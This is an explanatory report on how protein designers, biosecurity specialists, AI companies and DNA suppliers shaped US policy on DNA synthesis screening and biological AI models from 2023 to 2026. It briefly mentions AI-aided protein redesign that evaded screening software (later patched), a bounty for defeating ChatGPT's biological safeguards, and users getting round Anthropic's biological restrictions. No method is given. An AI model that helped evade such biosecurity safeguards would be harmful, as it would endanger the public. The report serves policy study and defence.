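# How protein designers and biological AI researchers influence AI biosecurity policy

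## Who are the protein designers, and which government decisions concern them?

Protein designers make new proteins with shapes or functions chosen in advance. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what the folded protein can do, such as speed up a chemical reaction or bind to a virus. For most of the history of biotechnology, scientists made small changes to proteins found in nature. Protein designers instead start with the function they want and look for an amino acid sequence that will perform it.

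AI has made that search much faster. Developers train a biological AI model mainly on biological data, such as protein structures or genomes, so that it can predict or generate biological molecules. Policy texts often use the older phrase "biological design tool". In a typical project, one model generates a backbone, the path the folded chain should take through space. A second generates amino acid sequences likely to fold along that path, and a third predicts the structure of each sequence as a check. The researchers then order DNA that encodes the best candidates and test the resulting proteins in the laboratory, where many fail.

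Protein designers helped create the COVID-19 vaccine SKYCovione, which South Korea approved in 2022. Researchers at the University of Washington in Seattle designed two proteins that assemble themselves into a ball-shaped particle. Its surface carries 60 copies of the part of the coronavirus that attaches to human cells, so the immune system encounters many copies of its target. In *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, the university's Institute for Protein Design lists a contribution to the first computationally designed protein medicine among its achievements. The researchers designed the particle before the current AI models existed, using physics-based software that did a similar job more slowly and with more failures. The institute's director, David Baker, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design.

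The methods that make protein design useful could in principle also help someone make a harmful protein. Many toxins are proteins, and viruses depend on proteins to enter cells and escape antibodies. Specialists also worry that a designer might change a known toxin enough that biosecurity software no longer recognised it, while the protein still worked. The evidence for this risk is stronger than the evidence that anyone can design a new and more dangerous agent.

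### Why DNA synthesis is the usual point of control

A protein design is a string of letters in a computer file. To make the protein, a laboratory normally obtains DNA that encodes it and puts the DNA into cells, which produce the protein. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) that the usefulness and danger of an AI-generated design are only predictions until someone synthesises and tests it. Most laboratories buy their longer pieces of DNA from specialist companies, so a fairly small number of firms see the exact sequences that a very large number of laboratories are about to use.

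Concern about those orders predates AI design. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook in New York reported making a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces most later policy to that result. In 2018 Canadian virologists did the same with horsepox, a relative of smallpox whose genome many experts had thought too large to build. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reasoned in its revised screening guidance (Federal Register, 2023) that synthesis had removed the need to obtain a natural pathogen. AI extends the concern to agents that have no natural source.

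In synthesis screening, a company that sells DNA or RNA checks each order, and the customer who placed it, before shipping. The company's software divides the ordered sequence into short windows, 200 letters long under the older US guidance and 50 under the newer, and looks for the closest match to each in a reference database. It also translates the DNA into the amino acids it could encode, because many different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein. If the closest match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, a human expert reviews the order and the company asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. The company then ships the order, refuses it, or reports it to the FBI. Policy texts call a stretch of DNA with such a match a "sequence of concern", and much of the technical argument is over which sequences should count as one.

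Recordkeeping, or logging, is a separate safeguard. The company stores its orders so that investigators can later trace a harmful sequence to its buyer, even if the software missed it.

AI design makes the part of this procedure that relies on resemblance less reliable. In October 2025 a team from Microsoft, several DNA synthesis companies and other organisations showed that AI could help redesign proteins so that some screening tools missed them. According to Epstein and colleagues, the same team helped to write a software patch, after which the tools flagged 97% of the malicious orders. This is good evidence about the software, but it doesn't show how many of the redesigned proteins would have worked.

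Other gaps have nothing to do with AI. In May 2024 three biosecurity researchers, Edison, Toner and Esvelt, reported that 36 of the 38 companies they tested were willing to supply DNA that a buyer could have used to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. The industry called the test misleading because the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppliers also cannot see what customers make with benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

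How much people think these decisions matter depends on who they think could misuse biology, and how. Epstein and colleagues found that some well-informed people regard screening rules as largely performative, since institutions already oversee the laboratories that buy most of the DNA. Sceptics have long argued that hands-on skill is the bigger barrier. Others value screening mainly because it protects the DNA industry from liability and scandal. A third group fears that AI assistance will enable many more people to engineer a pandemic, and wants universal checks. These groups disagree more about how likely misuse is than about how it would happen, which helps explain why people who rate the danger very differently can support the same screening rule.

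### Four groups and what each has at stake

The designers are the researchers who build or use biological AI models. Their most prominent centre is the Institute for Protein Design. A wider association of laboratories, the Rosetta Commons, jointly develops Rosetta, the protein-modelling software that Baker's laboratory began. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US non-profit for researchers who engineer living systems of all kinds, has a broader scope and does more routine policy work. It gathered views for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on how companies should carry out and prove their screening, and published the results as *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (EBRC, 2025).

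Designers stand to lose, above all, the freedom to build models, publish them and share the code. They also depend on federal grants, open biological data and cheap, quick DNA, since one project can involve hundreds of orders. Their best-known policy request, the Institute for Protein Design's call for all synthetic DNA worldwide to be screened and logged, fits those interests. Such a rule would cause designers some delay and expense as customers, but it would not restrict their models, and suppliers would do most of the work. DNA synthesis is also a sensible place for a safeguard, for the physical reasons above, so it is impossible to tell from the request alone whether it was made out of caution or convenience.

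Biosecurity specialists work mainly on preventing the misuse of biology. Many work at organisations such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the research organisation RAND. They write policy proposals and do much of the practical work needed to make policies usable. The Center for Health Security gave laboratories and suppliers guidance on complying with the 2024 federal framework in *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, and it kept a public list of suppliers that had attested to compliance. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science distributes free screening software.

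These specialists don't sell DNA or AI models, but their organisations depend on funders and governments continuing to take the risk seriously. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of one biosecurity funder, Sentinel Bio, which include having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers while DNA stays cheap and easy for legitimate buyers to get. Specialists do not favour every restriction. When President Trump ordered new limits on pathogen research in May 2025, NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed the order's screening provisions but warned that other parts threatened research that protects Americans.

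General-purpose AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build models that converse and write code on almost any subject. The fear is mostly that a chatbot could coach an amateur attacker, although Google DeepMind also makes specialised protein models and so is partly a protein designer itself. These companies want to avoid enabling a disaster, and they have a strong interest in how governments regulate their products. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic published a policy proposal in June 2026 that combined duties for AI developers with measures to help society withstand biological and cyber threats. OpenAI was offering up to $50,000 to people who could defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Safeguards can also hinder customers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some users had got round its biological restrictions. It described them as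 working scientists and did not assert that they meant harm.

The controls apply to the DNA synthesis companies, which carry most of the burden. Their main body is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which five firms founded in November 2009 around a common screening protocol. Its members agree to keep screening records for at least eight years. Seven firms had formed an earlier consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for well-defined regulation before anything went wrong. A 2004 law against making smallpox virus had alarmed them because its wording arguably also covered the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine.

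Screening costs these firms money that competitors can save by skipping it. The price of DNA per letter has fallen steeply, but having an expert examine a suspicious match costs as much as ever. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automated check, then withdrew it within months after critics called it less effective. A universal legal requirement would remove the advantage of skipping screening, which is one reason major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole American market (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

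### The US decisions, 2023 to 2026

A working scientist made one of the first proposals to screen every order. George Church, a synthetic biologist at Harvard, circulated it in 2004, along with ideas for licensing equipment and for a clearinghouse to investigate suspicious orders. Two years later a federal advisory board recommended tying research money to the use of suppliers that screen. HHS issued guidance in 2010, but companies were free to ignore it. The main decisions since then are these:

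- **30 October 2023.** President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Its biological section, in the Federal Register (2023), told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework within 180 days, and commissioned a study of biological AI models from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.
- **29 April 2024.** OSTP released its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed it.
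- **20 January 2025.** President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the US Code note that CustomsMobile reproduces. The screening framework remained.
- **5 May 2025.** Trump signed Executive Order 14292, published as the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. He gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and 120 days to rewrite the rules on dangerous pathogen research.
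- **July 2025.** The administration published America's AI Action Plan, which kept synthesis screening among its priorities.
- **July 2026.** The administration set out new rules on dangerous pathogen research in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It leaves purely computational work free unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved.
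- **5 November 2026.** The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which replaces the 2024 framework and takes full effect in October 2027.

The 2024 framework was the first federal policy to make screening a condition of research funding. Suppliers had to screen orders, verify customers who bought sequences of concern, report suspicious purchases and keep records for at least three years. They certified their own compliance because the government had no way to check it. OSTP planned a stricter second stage for October 2026, when suppliers would have to use the 50-letter window and look for dangerous sequences that a buyer had split across several orders.

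OSTP also made a change to the text between April and September 2024 that mattered to scientists. The April version covered any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin, including stretches with no known role in disease. The September version focused on sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity. Epstein and colleagues attribute the change to feedback from stakeholders and call it a significant break with the previous decade of policy, whereas OSTP presented it as a clarification that suppliers could exempt harmless sequences. OSTP had provided an email address for this feedback. Outsiders can compare the two versions, but they cannot see who asked for what because there is no public docket, the official file of comments on a government notice.

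The framework's central requirement was due to bind researchers from 26 April 2025, but Trump ordered the framework's replacement nine days later. The new version arrived 15 months after his deadline. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from academic researchers who did not know which guidance applied. Some thought the voluntary HHS recommendations of 2023 applied again, while others believed the abandoned framework had cancelled them.

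None of these decisions forbids scientists in the United States from building or publishing a biological AI model. Executive Order 14110 came closest to regulating the models themselves. It imposed reporting requirements for very large models, which lapsed when Trump revoked the order. The July 2026 research policy applies once someone plans to create or modify an organism from a computer design, and OSTP is to convene a group to monitor the computational work. The Congressional Research Service observed that the November screening policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

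Almost all of the government's leverage here comes from its grants. Research without federal money escapes most of it, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that such research makes up a quarter of the human pathogen research done in the United States. Trump's 2025 order called for a strategy to reach this work, including proposals for new legislation where existing powers fell short. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening to the whole market, but neither had become law by mid-November 2026. The current policies are also executive ones, so a later president can replace them as quickly as Trump replaced Biden's.

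### How a scientist can reach these decisions

US agencies normally have to publish a draft and take comments before they issue a binding regulation. Executive orders and grant conditions carry no such general duty, so whether officials consult scientists on them, and which scientists, is largely up to the officials. Executive Order 14110 told the Department of Homeland Security to consult experts on AI and on weapons of mass destruction, from AI companies and universities among other places. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, asked at the time whether ordinary life scientists would be involved as well. They have several ways to make themselves heard:

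- Comment letters: public when the agency opens a docket or the sender publishes the letter, as EBRC did with *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025).
- Testimony to Congress: public when it is given at an open hearing, with the witness's name and written statement.
- Journal articles and reports: public, though officials seldom disclose which ones they read.
- Open letters and pledges: public, with signatures, like the June 2026 letter to Congress behind FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).
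- Official advisory bodies and National Academies studies: members and final reports are usually public, while much of the drafting happens in private.
- Workshops and consultations: partly public, since the organisers may publish a summary but rarely record who said what.
- Emails to officials: no public record unless someone releases them.
- Private meetings and telephone calls: usually no public record of what anyone said, even when the meeting itself is known.
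- Jobs in government: the appointment is often public, but the advice a scientist gives inside the building usually is not.

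## How can one tell whether a scientist's advice changed a policy?

Influence on policy can mean at least four things. Access means that officials heard the advice, by reading a letter or holding a meeting. Agenda-setting means that the advice led officials to consider a problem or a remedy, whatever they later did about it. A change in the text means that the advice changed the wording of an order, rule or law. An effect in practice means that laboratories, companies or agencies then behaved differently.

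Any of these steps can happen without the next. For example, a scientist who got a clause into the short-lived 2024 screening framework would have changed its text, but quite possibly very little in any laboratory.

Access is usually the easiest to document, though how easy depends on the agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, writes memoranda of its meetings with people who want to shape its rules. *SEC Rulemaking* (2025) analysed 5,700 such memoranda alongside 84,826 written comments. Scientists' private conversations about DNA screening usually leave no comparable record.

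Successful advice can also leave no text at all. Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, studied off-the-record lobbying in *Ex Parte* (2011). She argued that interest groups lobby agencies early to get some proposals onto the agenda and keep others off it. The US has no ban on publishing biological AI models, which suits most designers, but one can't tell from this whether someone talked officials out of a ban or no official ever wanted one.

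### A matching letter that changed nothing

Suppose a health agency decides in January to make DNA suppliers keep records of their orders for five years. It chooses five years because the suppliers' trade body already asks that of its members. In March a well-known protein designer, who has not seen the draft, sends the agency a letter asking for eight measures, one of which is keeping order records for five years. In June the agency publishes its policy and thanks the designer and forty other people for helpful comments.

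The designer's letter had no influence on the policy, even though it came first, gave exactly the same figure, and was acknowledged by the agency. The figure was already in the draft policy two months before the letter arrived, and the designer and the agency had both taken it from the trade body. The letter also made eight requests, and a list that long is likely to match something in a policy.

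An outsider would need the January draft to find this out. If that draft had said three years, the letter would be a serious candidate for the cause of the change, and the next job would be to find out who else wrote to the agency that spring. Five questions catch most mistakes of this kind:

1. Did the advice come before the decision? Officials often settle a text well before they publish it, so the date of the choice matters more than the date of the announcement.
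2. Does the text match the advice in specific wording or numbers? Hundreds of people want suppliers to screen DNA. An unusual definition that only one group had proposed points much more clearly to that group, especially if it appears in a later version of the text and not in an earlier one.
3. Did officials cite the advice? A citation proves that somebody noticed it. In NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a request for public views, the agency pointed to protein designers' voluntary commitments as a step the scientific community had taken. The designers had reached the agency, but the citation gives no sign that NIST would otherwise have acted differently.
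4. Had others already asked for the same thing? Church proposed screening every DNA order in 2004, so nobody writing in 2023 can claim the idea. A later supporter may still have added weight to it.
5. Would the decision plausibly have been the same without the advice? Nobody can rerun history, but earlier drafts, internal emails, officials' own accounts and comparisons with similar provisions all help.

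Advice that arrived after a decision cannot have caused it, although its author may have made the same argument in private beforehand. Answers to the other questions can only show that influence is more or less likely. A confident claim of influence needs several good answers, which must include one about what would have happened without the advice.

### Do public comments change US rules?

Political scientists have studied this question for decades in federal regulation. It is easier to study there than in DNA policy because researchers can compare an agency's draft, called a proposed rule, with the final rule and see what people asked for in between.

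In *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, Yackee (2018) reviewed this research, including her own study of almost 1,500 comments on 40 rules from four agencies. Human coders recorded which way the commenters wanted each rule to move, which way it moved, and what happened to each commenter's main requests. The rules tended to move in the direction the comments favoured, and the final versions often included interest groups' specific recommendations. Agencies responded less when Congress had given them clear instructions.

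Other researchers in her review found few major changes after the comment period, and the kind of request seems to matter a lot. In *When Will They Listen?*, Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University found that agencies made changes in response to more than half of the comments that only asked for clearer language, but substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. Who comments matters too. Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and found that business commenters influenced the final rules, while other commenters did not.

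Language models have since let researchers work on a far larger scale. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies, and used language models to pair individual claims in the comments with individual provisions in the rules. Where an agency had modified a provision, it adopted the wording of 10.8% of the matching comments and addressed the substance of another 11.8% in its own words. For provisions the agency had added, the figures were 26% and 32%.

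Those percentages cover only comments already paired with a provision that changed, so they overstate an ordinary letter's chance of influencing a policy. In a blind check, human reviewers agreed with 80% of the labels for direct borrowing. Like the invented letter above, even a correct label shows only that the words match, not where the agency got them.

In the same data, an agency's final rule took up a comment's wording 74% of the time when the agency stated that it agreed with the comment, and 2.6% of the time when it disagreed. Agencies disagreed with 35% of the comments they answered and fully agreed with only 25%. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a separate study by Love of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge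 comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. A bare mention of a scientist's letter is therefore weak evidence that the letter changed the policy, and a mention that adopts its argument is much better evidence.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, come closest to asking what would have happened without the comments. They divided Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules into 12,243 obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, and checked which ones the agency revised. It revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

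At EPA, 51.5% of obligations that attracted little or no comment still changed before the final rule, so a change that follows a scientist's advice may not have been caused by it. Comments may not explain the extra 17.5 points for heavily discussed obligations either, since contentious rules could attract both more comments and more revision. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for those with many comments, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, which is compatible with no effect. Revision rates may be quite different for a short White House policy than for a long EPA rule, and nobody has a comparable base rate for DNA screening.

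Scientists might hope to have more influence than other commenters because they bring evidence. Tran and colleagues found that, in 2,664 comments on 40 federal notices about AI, universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research than businesses did in comments of the same length. They did not measure whether agencies used that research. In *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, Costa, Desmarais and Hird examined how the research cited in the EPA's impact analysis of a major proposal changed after the comment period. According to Fan and Yao's summary of the result, some types of commenter had more influence than others.

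Even when many rules match a group's preferences, the match does not show why the agency chose them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* presents evidence that SEC rules reflect the preferences of firms, large investors and professional associations more than those of others. It does not call this regulatory capture, the control of an agency by the interests it regulates, because the SEC could have had good reasons of its own.

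Comparing a proposed rule with the final one also misses any influence that came before the proposal. Yackee's review describes work on 36 Department of Transportation rules for which the department had invited comments before drafting. Early commenters appeared to shape what the department proposed, and they sometimes stopped rules they opposed. Lobbying also continues after the comment period. The White House budget office reviews significant regulations before agencies issue them, and Haeder and Yackee studied more than 1,500 that went through this review. According to Yackee's summary of their work, the text of regulations that drew lobbying during the review changed by an average of 18%.

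### Why a request for information gives commenters less leverage

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule. In 2015 the Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* that they must also respond to significant ones. Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that lower courts had long treated such responses as part of reasoned decision-making. An agency that ignores a serious objection risks having a court strike down the rule, but it doesn't have to accept the objection. Yackee describes the public's right as one to participate, not to influence.

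A request for information (RFI) comes earlier and carries no such duty. Agencies generally issue one while they are deciding whether to act at all and what general approach to take, according to *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. ACUS recommends that an agency that later proposes a rule explain how the replies to its RFI shaped the proposal, but this recommendation isn't binding and doesn't apply if the agency never proposes a rule.

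The wording of RFIs reflects this freedom. NIST said in 2024 that replies about biological and chemical AI models "may inform" its approach. The National Science Foundation promised to consider comments on its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), but it required every commenter to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the contents "without attribution". The absence of a scientist's name from the finished plan is therefore almost no evidence about whether their advice changed it.

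Influence through a request for information (RFI) is harder for researchers to trace too, because there is usually no draft to compare with the result. But RFIs come early, and officials are easier to interest in a new remedy before they have chosen one. An RFI may therefore be a better way for a scientist to shape the agenda than to change particular wording.

Most US decisions on DNA screening are executive orders or grant conditions, which don't give commenters a right to a reply either. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) also exempts general statements of policy from notice and comment, and lets agencies skip the step for ordinary rules if they have good cause. Agencies often use such exemptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted roughly 600 final rules at six science agencies in the first six months of Trump's second term, and *Access Denied*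 (Minovi, 2025) reports that 182 of them had no comment period.

### What two theories predict for a small technical field

The best-known account of expert influence is a 1992 article by the political scientist Peter Haas in the journal *International Organization*. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. In Haas's account, officials turn to such a network when they face a problem they don't understand. Its members explain the problem and which responses make sense, and some then take government posts and build those ideas into routine policy. His cases included efforts to control chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

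Haas's theory predicts that even a tiny field can have a lot of influence if officials are uncertain and the experts agree. Protein designers plausibly meet those conditions on synthesis screening, where people with very different views of the danger support similar rules. The theory predicts that they have less influence on whether biological AI models are restricted, because experts disagree about how likely misuse is. A standard objection is that officials can choose experts who already agree with them. To answer it, one would have to show that the experts reached their view before the officials did.

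John Kingdon put much less weight on agreement among experts. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on his interviews with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport. It describes three streams that run largely independently: problems that catch officials' attention, remedies that specialists develop, and political events such as elections. A major change becomes likely when the three meet during a brief "policy window". People he called policy entrepreneurs spend years promoting a remedy and try to attach it to whatever problem is prominent when the window opens.

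In Kingdon's account, presidents and members of Congress do most to decide which problems get attention, while academics and career officials have more influence over the available remedies. A small technical field would seldom open a policy window, but it could have a workable proposal ready when one opened. The history of DNA screening fits this fairly well, since the idea was almost 20 years old when alarm about AI helped get it into Executive Order 14110. However, windows are easy to identify in hindsight, and critics have long complained that the theory does little to predict when the next one will open.

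Kingdon's version of success makes credit hard to assign. By the time a policy window opens, many people have usually asked for the same remedy, so a scientist who did useful work for years will struggle to show that the idea was distinctively theirs. Coalitions create the same difficulty. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies change their rules more readily for coalitions of diverse organisations, Grossmann reports in *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. Protein designers who sign a joint letter with DNA companies and security experts may well make it more likely to change policy, but they also make it nearly impossible to tell what their own signatures added.

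## What came of the meetings where protein designers met officials and policy experts?

On 25 October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design brought designers and policy experts together in Seattle for what it calls the first AI safety summit on protein science. The guests included academics from around the world, companies, research funders, DNA screening experts and specialists in emergency preparedness. OSTP also took part, according to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*, which does not identify the officials who came or describe what they told the designers.

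The participants agreed on fairly little. The institute said it would join a wider effort to write voluntary guidelines for researchers, which might, for example, require them to report worrying research practices. It promised to maintain "open and transparent communication" with the agencies responsible for AI safety. It also supported screening by DNA manufacturers and was already talking to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about strengthening it. The published results include no call for new laws or for limits on AI models.

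The guidelines became the designers' public commitments of March 2024, which emerged from discussions during and after the summit, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. NIST cited these commitments later that year.

The other development began before the Seattle summit. While preparing for a workshop there, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, teamed up with a colleague to study AI and DNA screening, The Tech (2025) reported. Their project grew into the October 2025 study that led to a patch for screening software. Horvitz might have taken up the problem anyway, but this is the best evidence that the summit had a practical effect. Companies changed their own software without any government decision.

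### Did the summit affect Executive Order 14110?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 five days after the summit. In its announcement, the institute noted that the order had come "days after" and quoted the White House's promise of strong new standards for synthesis screening. A reader could easily conclude that the summit helped bring about those standards, although the institute didn't claim this.

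The Seattle meeting is unlikely to have had a large effect on Biden's order, which came five days later. The order gave separate tasks and deadlines to the Departments of Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and the Treasury, among others, and officials could hardly have worked all of this out in that time. Others had also been pressing the White House on AI and biology for months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, sent OSTP its comment *How AI Can Help Prevent Biosecurity Disasters* (2023) in July. Helena, an organisation that convenes experts on global problems, held a meeting similar to the Seattle one in mid-2023, according to *Over 150 Scientists Commit to Ensure AI Safety in Synthetic Biology Research*.

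RAND's advice matches the order most closely. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, five weeks before the summit. They included compulsory screening of synthetic genetic material and security rules for AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure that also appeared in the order. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had previously worked at OSTP and the National Security Council.

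RAND also seems to have helped with the drafting. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND demanding an account of its role (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which covers AI safety and security. RAND's spokesperson had described the help more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

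Cruz, who was attacking the order, exaggerated when he wrote that it included all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessments of the most powerful models, and wanted the government to be able to hold back unsafe ones. Biden only required companies to report the results of safety tests. Alstott also wanted screening of all synthesised material above a certain length, whereas Biden tied screening to federal research funding. Even so, the evidence that RAND influenced the order is much stronger than the evidence that the summit did, because RAND's advice came earlier, contained the same unusual number and reportedly reached the White House as draft text.

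The summit is more likely to have influenced the screening framework that OSTP wrote over the next six months, since at least one person from the office had just heard protein designers and DNA screening experts discuss the subject. There was no public docket, so outsiders can't tell whether anything said in Seattle ended up in the framework.

### The reporting threshold for biological models

One provision of the order directly concerned the models that designers build. Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing very large AI models. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register), the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower.

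Companies above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their cybersecurity, who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns during training), and how the model had performed in safety tests. Those tests covered, among other things, whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain.

Nobody seems to have explained publicly why the White House chose 10²³. Alstott's testimony had no separate figure for biology. RAND reportedly worked on the section that contains both numbers, so it may have suggested the lower one too, but this is a guess. There is no sign that protein designers asked for the lower number.

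The threshold affected very few models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined nearly a hundred models and found one above it, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model trained with about 6 × 10²³ operations. Its developers were at Tsinghua University and the company BioMap Research, both in China, where a US reporting rule had little reach. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Training runs in the field had been growing eight- to tenfold each year, so successors to those models might have crossed it fairly soon.

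The designers' best-known tools took much less computing power to train. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues (2023) put the training of RoseTTAFold, the structure-prediction model from David Baker's laboratory, at no more than 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/270 of the threshold. They considered rules based on computing power impractical for biological design tools because the tools need so little of it.

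The wording left other gaps. Biden required "companies" to report on models, but required individuals and "other organizations" to report large computing clusters also. A university laboratory could therefore argue that the model rule didn't apply to it. The word "primarily" left another gap. Epoch AI calculated that a general-purpose model trained with 10²⁵ operations could take in all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences without triggering either threshold, because most of its training data would be text.

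Critics also doubted that the amount of computing was a good measure of danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that smaller models sometimes match or outperform larger ones, and that a developer could change the mix of training data to avoid having a model labelled biological. The argument for a threshold is that officials can check how much computing a model used before anyone knows what it can do. A threshold works better for chatbots, where the most capable models have usually needed the most computing, than for specialised protein tools.

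Designers' first reactions are harder to find than policy researchers'. Samuel Curtis, who became Rosetta Commons' first biosecurity fellow in 2024, called the provision "peculiar" and wondered whether computing power indicated risk and how much work the rule would create for developers. He already had views on the subject, having co-written the paper by Moulange and colleagues while at The Future Society, a policy organisation. More designers gave their views to NIST later in 2024.

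The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed permanent quarterly reporting (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal repeated the order's definition of covered models, which included being trained on "broad data" and having at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most protein models do not fit that description well. The law firm Akin Gump, in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, described a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and mentioned no lower threshold for biology.

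The biological threshold may therefore have been on its way out before President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. There is no evidence that a complaint from designers changed the department's mind, and the order's definition already pointed towards large general-purpose models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) presents the order as proof that governments can run a reporting system based on computing power, but they barely tried to run one for biological models.

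### The Rosetta Commons fellowship and the Washington workshop

Rosetta Commons took on Curtis in May 2024, using money from its software licensing fund and from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Protein designers therefore helped pay for their own link to policymakers, which is unusual among the arrangements described here.

Curtis had studied biochemistry and global affairs, and much of the job was explaining each field to people in the other. Curtis ran workshops at the association's summer and European conferences, surveyed scientists about what would make a design tool risky, and shadowed a researcher in Jeffrey Gray's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Gray and Curtis also wrote teaching material on biosecurity for the university's protein design courses. When NIST asked for views on biological AI models, Curtis and several volunteers wrote a reply that drew on the workshops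 and surveys. Rosetta Commons published Curtis's account of the year.

The fellowship ended with two days of events in Washington in January 2025. On the evening of 9 January, three researchers spoke to a policy audience at the Rockefeller Foundation about the history of protein design, how to teach it and its use in vaccines. The Responsible Biodesign Workshop followed on 10 January. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) lists Sentinel Bio and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which finances vaccine development, among the partners. About 40 people attended in person. Curtis also mentions about 80 stakeholders, who apparently joined remotely.

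The workshop opened with the designers' March 2024 commitments, and much of the discussion covered how to put them into practice. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), published in June, recommended DNA screening that could handle AI-designed sequences, assessments of the risks and benefits of design tools, and regular forums where scientists and policy staff could meet. Its 12 authors included Gray and Curtis, from CEPI's biosecurity staff, and Sebastian Rivera, a policy fellow at EBRC.

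Work went ahead in all three areas, but most of it did not originate in the meetings. Microsoft and the DNA companies had been working since 2023 on screening that is harder to evade with AI. Trump ordered a new federal screening policy in May 2025, a month before the recommendations came out, though participants could have spoken to officials before the order. The National Academies published a major assessment of biological AI tools in 2025. One of its co-chairs, Lynda Stuart, had led the Institute for Protein Design at the time of the Seattle summit, but Biden had commissioned the study in 2023.

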